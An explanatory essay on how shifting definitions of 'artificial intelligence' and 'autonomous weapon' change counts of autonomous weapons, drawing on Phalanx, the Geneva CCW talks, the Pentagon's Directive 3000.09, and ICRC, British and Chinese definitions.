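# How the Shifting Meaning of AI Distorts Counts of Autonomous Weapon Use

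## What an autonomous weapon is, and why counts disagree

An autonomous weapon system, in the broad sense, is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has switched it on. Navies have carried weapons that fit this description for more than forty years. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", in Geneva since 2014. Published totals range from none to hundreds, partly because people disagree about whether to count the older weapons.

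At about 11:30 p.m. on 30 January 2024, Houthi militants in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, and the American destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the region, announced little more than that. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that the ship stopped the missile at that range with its Phalanx, an old radar-guided gun. The gun fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, according to Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. American destroyers in the area had earlier hit such missiles at eight miles or more. A subsonic cruise missile flying at 900 km/h, an ordinary speed, covers a nautical mile in about seven seconds.

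Phalanx has an automatic mode in which the gun's computer detects an incoming object, classifies it as a threat and fires without a sailor picking the target. CENTCOM did not name the gun or its mode, so it is plausible but not documented that the Gravely used Phalanx this way. If the crew had set it to automatic, was it an autonomous weapon?

Many people would call Phalanx an autonomous weapon. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, lists it among the early autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that "select and engage targets without human intervention", which includes Phalanx. Others would leave it out. At the Geneva talks on 31 August 2026, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript, China's delegate argued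 that the "emerging technologies" under discussion should not include those that have existed for a long time. Russia's delegate wanted the definition to require the death of a person, which makes it hard to include a gun that shoots at uncrewed missiles. Norway's delegate said that some governments want to exclude close-in weapon systems, such as Phalanx.

Both sides agree on how the gun works. People who count it as an autonomous weapon define the category by mechanism, while people who leave it out define the category by what is new or what worries them. Kayser and Pletsch define it by mechanism, then explain that the gun causes little worry because it stays in one place, its users are beside it, and it attacks a simple class of objects, projectiles in the sky. A gun on a ship does move, but it guards only the space around it. Norway was similarly unworried and concluded that including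 such guns would do no harm.

### What the weapon does and what the person does

A weapon's sensors pick up signals, such as radar echoes that give an object's distance and speed, or heat registered by an infrared seeker. The weapon compares these signals with a stored pattern, called the target profile, rather than recognising "a missile" or "a tank" as such. The profile might be an object in the air closing fast on the ship for a ship's gun, or a certain kind of radar emission for a missile that hunts air defences. In *Target profiles* (2020), the British group Article 36 proposed defining these weapons by this matching process because the hardware comes in so many forms.

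An object can match the profile without being what the designers had in mind. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* gives the example of a sensor that has detected either a mobile rocket launcher or an ice-cream van.

Between the signal and the shot lie the critical functions, the tasks whose automation most definitions turn on:

- Identifying is deciding that a signal matches the profile.
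- Selecting is settling on one particular object, out of everything that might match, as the one to attack.
- Engaging is firing at that object or steering into it.

Italy's delegate told the August session that a weapon is autonomous when it performs all of these functions without further human intervention after activation. France's delegate added that a system falls outside the definition when a human does the targeting instead.

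Most of the disagreement is over the word "selecting". If an officer orders a weapon to attack tanks, and the weapon finds four and hits one, either the officer or the weapon could be said to have selected the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, argued in the same session that the weapon did, because the officer chose only a category of target. A government that counts the officer's order as the selection will list far fewer autonomous weapons.

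Military writers describe the person's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle from detection to firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for somebody to approve each target. With a human on the loop, it selects and fires by itself while somebody watches and can stop it, which is called supervised autonomy. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in. These labels describe a weapon's setting better than the weapon itself, since a crew can often switch the same weapon between modes. They also don't measure how much the person contributes. A sailor who has seven seconds to notice a missile, judge it and press a button is formally on the loop, but she may not be able to overrule the computer in practice.

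### Autonomy and AI

The software that does the matching comes in two broad kinds. In the first, engineers write the rules by hand, for example to fire when an object approaches above a set speed on a course that will bring it within a set distance of the ship. Anyone with the rules can work out afterwards why the gun fired. In the second, machine learning, engineers supply many examples, such as labelled pictures of vehicles, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers agree with the labels. Because nobody writes down what a tank looks like, it is harder for a user to know in advance what will set the weapon off, which is the main reason Kayser and Pletsch give for worrying about machine learning.

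"Artificial intelligence" is a looser term than either. Kayser and Pletsch borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A digital thermostat runs on two rules and nobody would call it AI, but it is unclear whether it would become AI at 17 rules or at 20. Today many people use the term almost as a synonym for machine learning. In that sense, a weapon can be autonomous without using AI, or use AI without being autonomous.

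Phalanx, designed in the 1970s, is autonomous without using AI, since it works from radar measurements and fixed criteria. Lavender appears to be the reverse case. The magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that the Israeli army was using this machine-learning system to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and that officers then approved the strikes, often after about twenty seconds. The army disputes this and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the magazine's account is right, the system brought AI close to the decision to kill, but it fired nothing, and a human approved each target.

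Chile's delegate drew the line in the same place at the August session. He said the description under discussion was not restricted to systems with AI, and that it excluded AI systems that leave humans to identify or engage targets. So a list of "AI weapons" might contain Lavender and omit Phalanx, while a list of "autonomous weapons" would do the opposite. This distinction is a bit uncomfortable, because a person who takes twenty seconds to approve a target may not exercise much more judgement than a sailor supervising an automatic gun.

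People have confused AI with autonomy for years. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, said in 2017 that machine learning causes confusion in the debate about autonomous weapons. The SIPRI study he led traced the technology that lets weapons acquire targets by themselves back to the 1970s, long before machine learning was much use for this.

### The Geneva talks and the law of war

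Governments argue about these words mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other particular weapons. The parties agreed in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and they work by consensus, so one government can block a decision. On 4 September 2026 their expert group adopted a working characterization of a "lethal autonomous weapon system", which the international lawyer Aurel Sari judged a mixed success in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported that in November the parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of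 treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed this to American and Russian opposition. Because no treaty defines the term, anyone counting uses of autonomous weapons has to choose a definition.

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, requires the people who plan and carry out an attack to direct it only at military objectives, and to hold back when they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They must also verify the target, and the Lieber Institute article argues that this means verifying the specific person or object under attack, not a category in the abstract. The question of the officer and the four tanks therefore matters to lawyers as well as to people making lists.

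The law does not prohibit autonomy as such. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to distinguish military from civilian targets limits how armies may use autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on existing ones. Pakistan's delegate made the related point that the characterization in the Geneva text identifies which systems the talks concern but does not itself prohibit any. Listing Phalanx as an autonomous weapon therefore does not imply that it is unlawful.

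### What a count measures

A count of autonomous weapons can cover types of weapon, states that hold them, or occasions of use, and the totals can be very different for the same hardware. Suppose twenty navies have the same model of ship's gun. In one year, crews switch it to automatic on a hundred nights, and it fires once. That is one type, twenty states, and either one occasion of use or a hundred, depending on whether standing guard in automatic mode counts as use.

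In a statement to the Geneva talks, the United States (2020) asked whether the concern is about a type of weapon or about how people use it, and gave the example of a missile that can select and attack enemy tanks. A crew that fires this missile at one tank already in view has chosen the target, but a crew that fires it over a ridge, toward whatever tanks may be there, lets the missile select the target. A list of weapon types has to classify the missile the same way in both cases, while a list of uses can classify each shot separately.

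Each kind of count also needs different evidence. Manuals and sales brochures often show what a type of weapon can do, and procurement records show who has bought it. Counting occasions of use requires knowing which mode the crew had set and who picked the target, and armed forces seldom publish that. Counts of occasions are therefore likely to be the least reliable. The Gravely shootdown is a typical example. An American command announced it within days and the press covered it widely, but the official statement leaves the main question open.

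Writers can easily slip from one unit or category to another. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch wrote of growing reports that autonomous weapons "are already being deployed on the battlefield". Under the definition in its next sentence, that deployment began decades ago. The organisation presumably means newer weapons that roam more widely and can attack people, but these are a narrower group than its definition covers.

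When a count changes from one year to the next, there are three possible causes.

The simplest reason for a count of autonomous weapons to rise is that engineers build new types, states buy them and armies fire them. There is real growth of this kind. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a paper from Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty on such weapons, describes a move from fixed, mostly defensive systems toward weapons that operate over larger areas and for longer.

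Counts can also differ because better information becomes available. On the day of the Gravely shootdown, someone relying on CENTCOM's announcement had no reason to record a use of Phalanx. By 1 February 2024, a defence official had confirmed its use to Military Times, so the same person could add one to the count even though no gun had fired in between.

Finally, counts can disagree because the definition has changed, and the Geneva drafts show how quickly that can happen. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's draft of December 2025, kept a weapon in the category even if an operator had set the parameters of its target. The June 2026 draft added an exception for weapons whose operators determine the specific target, and Norway's delegate called it "a marked step back". Suppose a crew sends a loitering munition, an expendable aircraft with a warhead that can circle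 while it searches, after one particular vehicle and leaves it to search for hours. That weapon fits the December wording but probably not the June wording. Brazil's delegate objected to this kind of gap. Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) urged governments not to reduce the scope of the wording any further.

A hypothetical example can separate the causes. Suppose a list had 10 types of weapon in 2015 and has 25 in 2025. Of the 15 additions, 5 entered service after 2015. The other 10 were already in service, but the compiler had not heard of 4 of them and the old definition excluded the remaining 6. Recounting 2015 with today's knowledge and definition gives 20 types, so the number of types in service grew by 25 percent, although the list grew by 150 percent.

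A change in definition can also hide growth. If armies add eight new types of weapon while a narrower definition removes eight old ones, the published total stays at 10, and a reader who looks only at the total will conclude that nothing has changed.

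## What "artificial intelligence" has meant, and which weapons it covered

Computer scientists use the term "AI effect" for the tendency to stop calling a technique "artificial intelligence" once it works and is familiar. If engineers had called Phalanx "artificial intelligence" in 1980 and later dropped the phrase, a list of "AI weapons" would have shrunk even if navies had kept all their guns. The AI effect could explain why few people think of an automatic gun as an AI weapon, but only if somebody once thought of the gun as AI.

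### The AI effect and the evidence for it

The best-known statement of the effect is "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Writers usually credit it to John McCarthy, who helped coin the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s. The quotation researcher O'Toole (2024) could trace the attribution only to October 2011, after McCarthy's death. Moshe Vardi repeated it in Communications of the ACM in 2012, and three popular books on AI then cited Vardi. McCarthy may well have said it, but the evidence is weak.

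The complaint itself is older. O'Toole lists versions from 1971 onward. In 1979 Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, there was "a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Prospect magazine quotes Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, making the same point more cheerfully: once researchers have worked out some part of AI, that part "stops being magical".

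People usually credit Larry Tesler, another computer scientist, with saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler corrected this in *Adages and Coinages*, writing that the original line, from around 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation is a joke about what researchers call their own field, but Tesler was talking about people who think intelligence makes humans special and so won't call anything a machine or an animal can do intelligent. A sailor who thought this way might have refused to call Phalanx intelligent on the day the navy installed it, in which case no label would have had to change.

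Most of the evidence for the effect is remarks like these from people who worked in AI or wrote about it, some of whom sound aggrieved at not getting credit. There are real cases too. O'Toole describes how early AI researchers got computers to do symbolic mathematics, such as integration, so well that the work became a branch of algorithm design. To show that the same thing happened to a weapon, one would need an early text that calls its software AI and a later text about the same software that doesn't.

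### What the Pentagon meant by AI in the 1980s

An obvious early source is DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan with which the Pentagon's research agency launched a large programme of military AI. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* puts the spending from 1983 to 1993 at more than $1 billion. When the plan came out in October 1983, Phalanx had been at sea for about three years, and the first cruiser with Aegis, which ties a ship's radar, computers and missiles together for air defence, had been in service for nine months.

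DARPA wanted to build a land vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system for the commander of a group of warships around an aircraft carrier. It used "AI" mainly to mean machine vision, speech recognition, the understanding of ordinary language, and expert systems. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as a long list of rules, separate from the code that applies them. The vehicle was to travel up to 50 km cross-country, and DARPA estimated that navigating would take about 6,500 rules and 7,000 rule firings a second. Expert systems at the time averaged 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 firings a second.

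The military AI of 1983 consisted largely of rules that people had written by hand, as did the software in an automatic gun. DARPA argued that expert systems were different in an important way, because people could change their rules quickly and the program could explain how it had reached a decision. It gave the example of a radar designed to acquire and track aircraft automatically. In a then-recent conflict, the other side, which owned the same model, sent aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four, and programmers at home needed several days to write a fix and fly it out.

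In this scheme, automatic weapons in service were in the same category as the radar. DARPA called precision-guided munitions "smart weapons", in quotation marks, and described them as using small-scale computer systems. It also contrasted "simple guided missiles" with the completely autonomous vehicles that the new technology might make possible.

A year later, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, examined the same subject. Its report *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) lists seven areas where machine intelligence, its preferred term for AI, might help the armed forces: autonomous vehicles, battle management, the pilot's assistant, electronic warfare, ballistic missile defence, war simulation and logistics. None of these was a weapon already in service. The panel also warned readers not to expect DARPA's plan to produce "smart weapons",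 since it was a plan for developing technology.

The same panel described the AI effect unusually clearly. It argued that compilers, which translate a programmer's instructions into machine code, were the first major example of machine intelligence. People did not classify them that way because the expression was "generally being reserved for that which remains to be demonstrated". The panel's argument shows that military advisers knew about the effect and thought it was distorting the vocabulary. But if "AI" meant whatever did not work yet, a gun that the navy had already bought could hardly have qualified.

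These official texts were also meant to win funding. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the computing research that DARPA's staff wanted to fund would not have won support in Washington by itself, so the agency's director helped build the pitch around three new military systems. An agency asking Congress to fund a new generation of technology has little reason to describe a gun already on the fleet's ships as an example of it. It would be better to check the agency's use of "artificial intelligence" against that of people who were trying to stop the programme.

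The main critics were in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American group formed in the early 1980s. Gary Chapman, who ran it, edited the 1987 book *Computers in Battle* with David Bellin. According to the chapter list that Jacky, a contributor, posted online, the book covered new weapons and AI in separate chapters, Chapman's "The New Generation of High-Technology Weapons" and Tom Athanasiou's "Artificial Intelligence as Military Technology". *Computing the Future* (1985), from the radical magazine Science for the People, made the same division, with one article on new conventional weapons and another on DARPA's programme. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* describes the programme as applying "artificial intelligence and other speculative technologies" to weapons. Frank Barnaby, a physicist and former director of SIPRI, called his 1986 book on the new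 weapons *The Automated Battlefield*.

Chapter headings are weak evidence, but critics had good reason to use the scarier word. If they had thought of homing missiles as AI, they could have said that AI was already killing people. Severo Ornstein, a founder of the group, also knew about the AI effect. According to O'Toole's list, he wrote in June 1985 that solved problems are "not AI anymore but just another computer program".

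Other writers of the period used a range of words for weapons that guided themselves:

- **Computerised.** *Micros In Command*, a magazine article written after the Falklands War of 1982, described the Exocet missile that sank HMS Sheffield as "guided by computer" and put it among the "microchip weapons".
- **Smart and brilliant.** "Smart" usually meant that a weapon could steer itself to a target somebody had pointed out. "Brilliant" meant that it could also find the target. The US Army used the word in the name of its Brilliant Anti-Tank munition, which listened for vehicles and then homed in on their heat.
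- **Intelligent.** After the 1991 Gulf War the inventor Kurzweil, in *May the Smartest Machine Win*, treated missiles that find their way by pattern recognition as examples of "intelligent computer technology".

Of these, Kurzweil's comes closest to calling a missile AI, and he had made his career in pattern recognition. The Air Force, meanwhile, seems to have associated the phrase with computer support rather than weapons. In the mid-1980s Colonel Clifton wrote a handbook on AI for the service's senior staff, and its foreword complains of a popular "buzzword" among people who worked with computer support systems. Similarly, SIPRI presented its 1987 book on arms and AI as a study of military decision-making.

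The division may have a historical cause. According to Bender (2026), McCarthy and his colleagues chose the term "artificial intelligence" partly to attract funding and partly to set themselves apart from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback founded by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. During the Second World War, Wiener had worked on predicting where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Phalanx does a much faster version of that job, so it comes from control engineering, which the founders of AI had deliberately left out of their field.

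### Legal definitions of AI

Legislators began to define AI long after Phalanx entered service, and they didn't agree on whether the term would cover a similar air-defence gun that runs on a single hand-written rule about an object's speed and course.

| Definition | Wording that settles the case | The gun's rule | A recogniser trained on pictures of tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act for fiscal 2019, section 238 | "without significant human oversight" | Probably AI | AI |
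| OECD, 2019 | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | AI | AI |
| OECD, 2023 | "infers, from the input it receives" | Unclear | AI |
| EU AI Act, with 2025 guidelines | "rules defined solely by natural persons" | Not AI | AI |

Section 238 of the American act gives five alternative descriptions of AI, and a system needs to fit only one. The first covers any artificial system that performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight". A gun in automatic mode on a rolling ship arguably does this when it shoots at missiles that could arrive at any time. A lawyer could reply that the circumstances are not very unpredictable, because the gun responds to one kind of object in one way. Still, on a natural reading, the wording Congress adopted for the Pentagon in 2018 covers weapons from the 1970s.

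The 2019 definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets policy standards, is looser still. It covers machine-based systems that make decisions influencing a real environment, for objectives set by humans. The gun fits easily, and so does Stuart Russell's two-rule thermostat if one reads the words literally. In 2023 the OECD rewrote the definition so that an AI system "infers" how to produce its output. Whether a computer infers anything when it compares a speed with a threshold depends on how one interprets the word.

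The EU's AI Act uses the 2023 wording almost unchanged, but its introductory text narrows the definition by excluding systems that run on rules defined solely by people to carry out operations automatically, a description that fits Phalanx. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so no European regulator will rule on Phalanx, but the introductory text still shows where a regulator would draw the line. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some programs that rely on classical heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores the positions. They include expert systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded.

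The chess example is a clear instance of the AI effect, since chess was for decades a favourite problem of AI researchers. The treatment of expert systems is more surprising. The Commission would probably count DARPA's planned navigator, with its 6,500 rules, as AI and leave out the automatic gun. DARPA drew the line in about the same place in 1983, so a person who calls Phalanx "not AI" today is not necessarily reinterpreting history.

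The choice of legal text greatly affects a count of AI weapons. A list based on the OECD's 2019 wording would have to include Phalanx and most homing missiles. Updating the list to the EU's wording would remove all the weapons that run on fixed rules, and the total would fall during years in which armies were buying more AI.

### "AI" as a selling point

Since about 2023 the trend has reversed, and arms companies now attach the AI label to weapons as prominently as they can. In October 2023 the Ukrainian firm Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone could find, identify and attack 64 types of Russian military object by itself. In December 2024 the German company Helsing launched the HX-2, which it calls an AI strike drone. Helsing advertises software that can search for a target, recognise it again and attack it after losing the radio link, with a person in or on the loop for critical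 decisions. In July 2025 Auterion, an American-German company, announced it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI "strike kits". These small computers mainly provide terminal guidance, in which the operator marks a target on a video screen and the software steers the drone over the last stretch, when jamming is likely to cut the link.

Saker's claim, if accurate, describes a weapon that selects its own targets, while the Auterion kit ordinarily follows a target that a person has already chosen. The American Maverick missile did something similar to the Auterion kit in 1972. The pilot locked the missile's television camera onto a tank, and the missile flew into the tank by keeping that patch of contrast centred in its view. At the time, people called Maverick a smart weapon or a television-guided one.

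The technology has changed as well as the name. A tracker trained on many images can follow a vehicle that turns, passes under trees or looks blurred, where one that follows contrast would often lose it. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) still described machine learning in weapons as experimental, so part of the recent growth in "AI weapons" must reflect real changes in software. But buyers can rarely tell from a brochure that advertises "AI" how much of the guidance a trained model does and how much is conventional tracking.

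Marketers have stretched the term "AI" far beyond weapons. A later article in Communications of the ACM criticised sellers for claiming to have put AI in washing machines. Not all machine learning researchers chose the name themselves. Artzi, in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, endorses the view that "AI" took over their field from the outside, through funding programmes and publicity. Defence firms have the same reason to use the term, because they sell to governments that now have budgets for AI.

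### The word that older missiles did carry

The AI effect is therefore a poor explanation for why lists of AI weapons omit Phalanx, Aegis and homing missiles. The evidence is fairly direct for homing missiles, because DARPA and its critics discussed them under other names. For Phalanx and Aegis, the case rests mostly on a lack of sources calling them AI, so it would be weakened if, for example, a 1978 sales brochure turned up that promised an artificially intelligent gun. The narrower modern use of "AI" to mean only machine learning did exclude some weapons, but these were mostly plans for expert systems.

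The meaning of "autonomous" has arguably shifted more than that of "artificial intelligence". In *Fiscal Year 1982 Research & Development Program*, Fossum (1981), then DARPA's director, told Congress about a cruise missile project called "Autonomous Terminal Homing". Two years later, DARPA's plan listed cruise missiles and certain "smart" munitions as examples of autonomous systems, and described some such systems as already useful in operations. The plan was inconsistent, because an earlier passage treated truly autonomous systems as beyond the computers of the time. Still, DARPA applied the word to missiles already in service, many of which American policy now calls only "semi-autonomous".

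## Official definitions of an autonomous weapon

DARPA could call a cruise missile autonomous in 1983 because the label had few consequences. Once governments wanted rules for autonomous weapons, they had to decide which weapons counted. Engineers offered them a three-step scale: automatic, automated and autonomous.

### Automatic, automated, autonomous

An automatic machine responds to one signal in one way, as a landmine does when somebody steps on it. An automated machine follows a longer list of rules and weighs several measurements, as Phalanx does. An autonomous machine works out for itself how to reach a goal, and its designers cannot list in advance everything it might do.

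The ICRC once used the scale too. In a 2011 report on the law of war, it classed sentry guns and some anti-vehicle mines as automated, and kept "autonomous" for weapons that could learn or adapt to changing circumstances, which nobody had in service. By 2016 it was using "autonomous" for any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, which included the sentry guns. Someone comparing the two documents could easily mistake the change in definition for a large increase in autonomous weapons.

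Engineers could not say where one step ended and the next began, partly because adding rules one at a time never produces an obvious jump. Predictability doesn't mark the boundary either, since it depends on the surroundings and on who is watching. A program with fixed rules may behave as expected on a test range but not in a harbour full of fishing boats, and it will surprise the programmer who wrote it less often than the sailor who uses it.

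A third difficulty is that one machine does many tasks. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a finer scale, of ten levels, for undersea robots. At the lowest level a person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides everything and ignores the person. At one level in between, the computer acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. The scale works for a single decision, but a drone can be near the top for flying and near the bottom for firing. In 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop arguing about levels of autonomy.

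Lawyers disliked the scale for a different reason. The law of war places duties on people, and a commander may know equally little about which vehicle a weapon will hit whether it runs on three rules or on a neural network. Most definitions therefore dropped the machine's intelligence as a criterion and used who selects the target instead. But the meaning of "select" was also unclear. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, complained to the Future of Life Institute that nobody really knew what the word meant in the American definition: "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?"

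### The American directive

The Pentagon's definition is in Directive 3000.09, which it published in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The weapon must be able to do both by itself. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can step in and stop an attack, but it is then classed as "operator-supervised".

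The definition doesn't require learning, lethal force or AI. A Pentagon official said that not all autonomous weapons would use AI (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). Phalanx meets the definition in its automatic mode. The Israeli Harpy, which was hunting for radars on its own by the early 1990s, arguably does too, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out.

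A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may search for, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, decide when to fire and home in. The category includes fire-and-forget missiles if crews use tactics that make the seeker likely to see only the chosen target when it switches on. Whether a missile qualifies therefore depends on the crew's plan as well as on the missile. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* similarly complains that C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, meets different Pentagon definitions in different modes.

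The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), used almost the same definition of an autonomous weapon. It had "human operator" where the new one has "operator", but both glossaries define an operator as a person, so nothing turned on that. Two less conspicuous edits matter more for a count:

- **Specific target group.** The 2012 glossary did not define this phrase. The 2023 glossary limits it to a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and rules out a general class of target or a particular model of tank. An officer who sends a weapon after a formation of four tanks is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the software decides which of the four to hit. If she sends it to look for tanks in general, the weapon is autonomous.
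- **Target selection.** In 2012 this meant the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged", which answers Roff's question, because a determination is a decision. In 2023 the Pentagon changed "determination" to "identification", which sounds more like detection. The same glossary lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify "potential targets" by itself, so the line now runs between identifying a potential target and identifying a target for engagement.

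Just Security argues that the Pentagon still does not explain how tightly bounded a target group must be. The 2023 wording seems to rule out "any armored vehicle" as too broad, but the article gives a harder example. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for them one by one, it is hard to tell whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected.

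Three senior officials must approve a weapon that meets the definition before formal development, and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They must verify, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. They also check the testing, the risks to things that are not targets, and the legal review.

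Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again targeting only equipment;
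- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

The Pentagon added the third exemption in 2023. The second describes Phalanx almost exactly, so the navy can accept that its gun is an autonomous weapon with very little consequence. A new American weapon that worked like Harpy would need both reviews.

The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In 2012 the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that limit, although another paragraph still requires a legal review of every such weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit the waivers and make the reviews transparent. Outside researchers cannot use the reviews to count autonomous weapons unless the Pentagon publishes them.

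The directive does not ban any weapon, as Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for it in 2023, told Breaking Defense. He called the revision "not a major policy change". The directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances.

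This may change soon. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The new version was due in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted, but by early December there was no public sign of one. A Senate committee has also put the review process into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would partly define "human judgment" by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop the weapon, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets.

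### The Red Cross definition

The ICRC's current definition, from a May 2021 position paper, is that autonomous weapons "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After a person activates the weapon, its sensors trigger the strike when they detect something that fits the target profile. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

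The test for the machine is therefore very easy to pass. The test for the human concerns knowledge, whereas the American one concerns selection and intention. Phalanx and Harpy both qualify, as do landmines, which the ICRC has called rudimentary autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's directive excludes by name.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* treats the American and ICRC definitions as variations on one predominant view, and they do agree on the core. They can still differ on cases like the officer and her formation of four tanks. Because she has selected a specific group of targets, the weapon isn't autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, but she doesn't know which tank it will hit, so it would be autonomous on a strict reading of the ICRC's.

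The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon includes many weapons that it does not want to ban. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people, and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. A gun that shoots at incoming missiles would meet both requirements.

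### Britain and China

In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, Britain's Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system could choose a course of action from several alternatives without depending on human oversight. Its overall activity would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be. The note classed systems that followed a predefined set of rules as automated, not autonomous.

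All of the conditions concern the machine's mental abilities. A weapon could meet them with or without human involvement, because the ministry allowed that human oversight and control might still exist. No weapon in service then or for years afterwards could have met the conditions. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's university, took the wording to imply something close to a self-aware general AI and considered it highly unlikely that any state would want such a weapon.

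That probably reads too much into "understanding". Software now exists that takes a commander's goal, plans several steps and carries them out. Scale AI markets the idea as "agentic warfare", Just Security reports. Such software arguably understands intent better than any weapon does, so the first military system to meet Britain's old definition might be staff planning software rather than a weapon.

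In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition as out of step with those of other governments. The ministry's 2022 policy on military AI shifted the focus from the machine to the people using it, requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can mean live supervision or setting the weapon's operating limits beforehand. The requirement governs how weapons are used and doesn't define which ones are autonomous. In December 2023 another Lords committee found that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon and recommended adopting one, but the government declined. The government had also stated in 2022 that Britain had no "fully autonomous" weapons and no intention of developing them, which is hard to check without a definition.

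China set a high threshold by a different route. In a working paper for the Geneva talks in April 2018, it listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- impossibility of termination, so that nobody can stop the device once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, in that it kills "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets";
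- evolution, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China presented these as characteristics of the category, and if a weapon needs all five, the category is empty. The simple contact mine used at sea, one of the oldest automatic weapons, may be the closest existing match. It is lethal, nobody controls it, it often cannot be switched off from a distance, and it will explode against any ship that touches it. It lacks only the fifth characteristic, because it never learns. Harpy also lacks the fourth, because it looks for radars. A weapon with all five would already be illegal, because the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks, and it would be of little use to a commander who might need to call it off.

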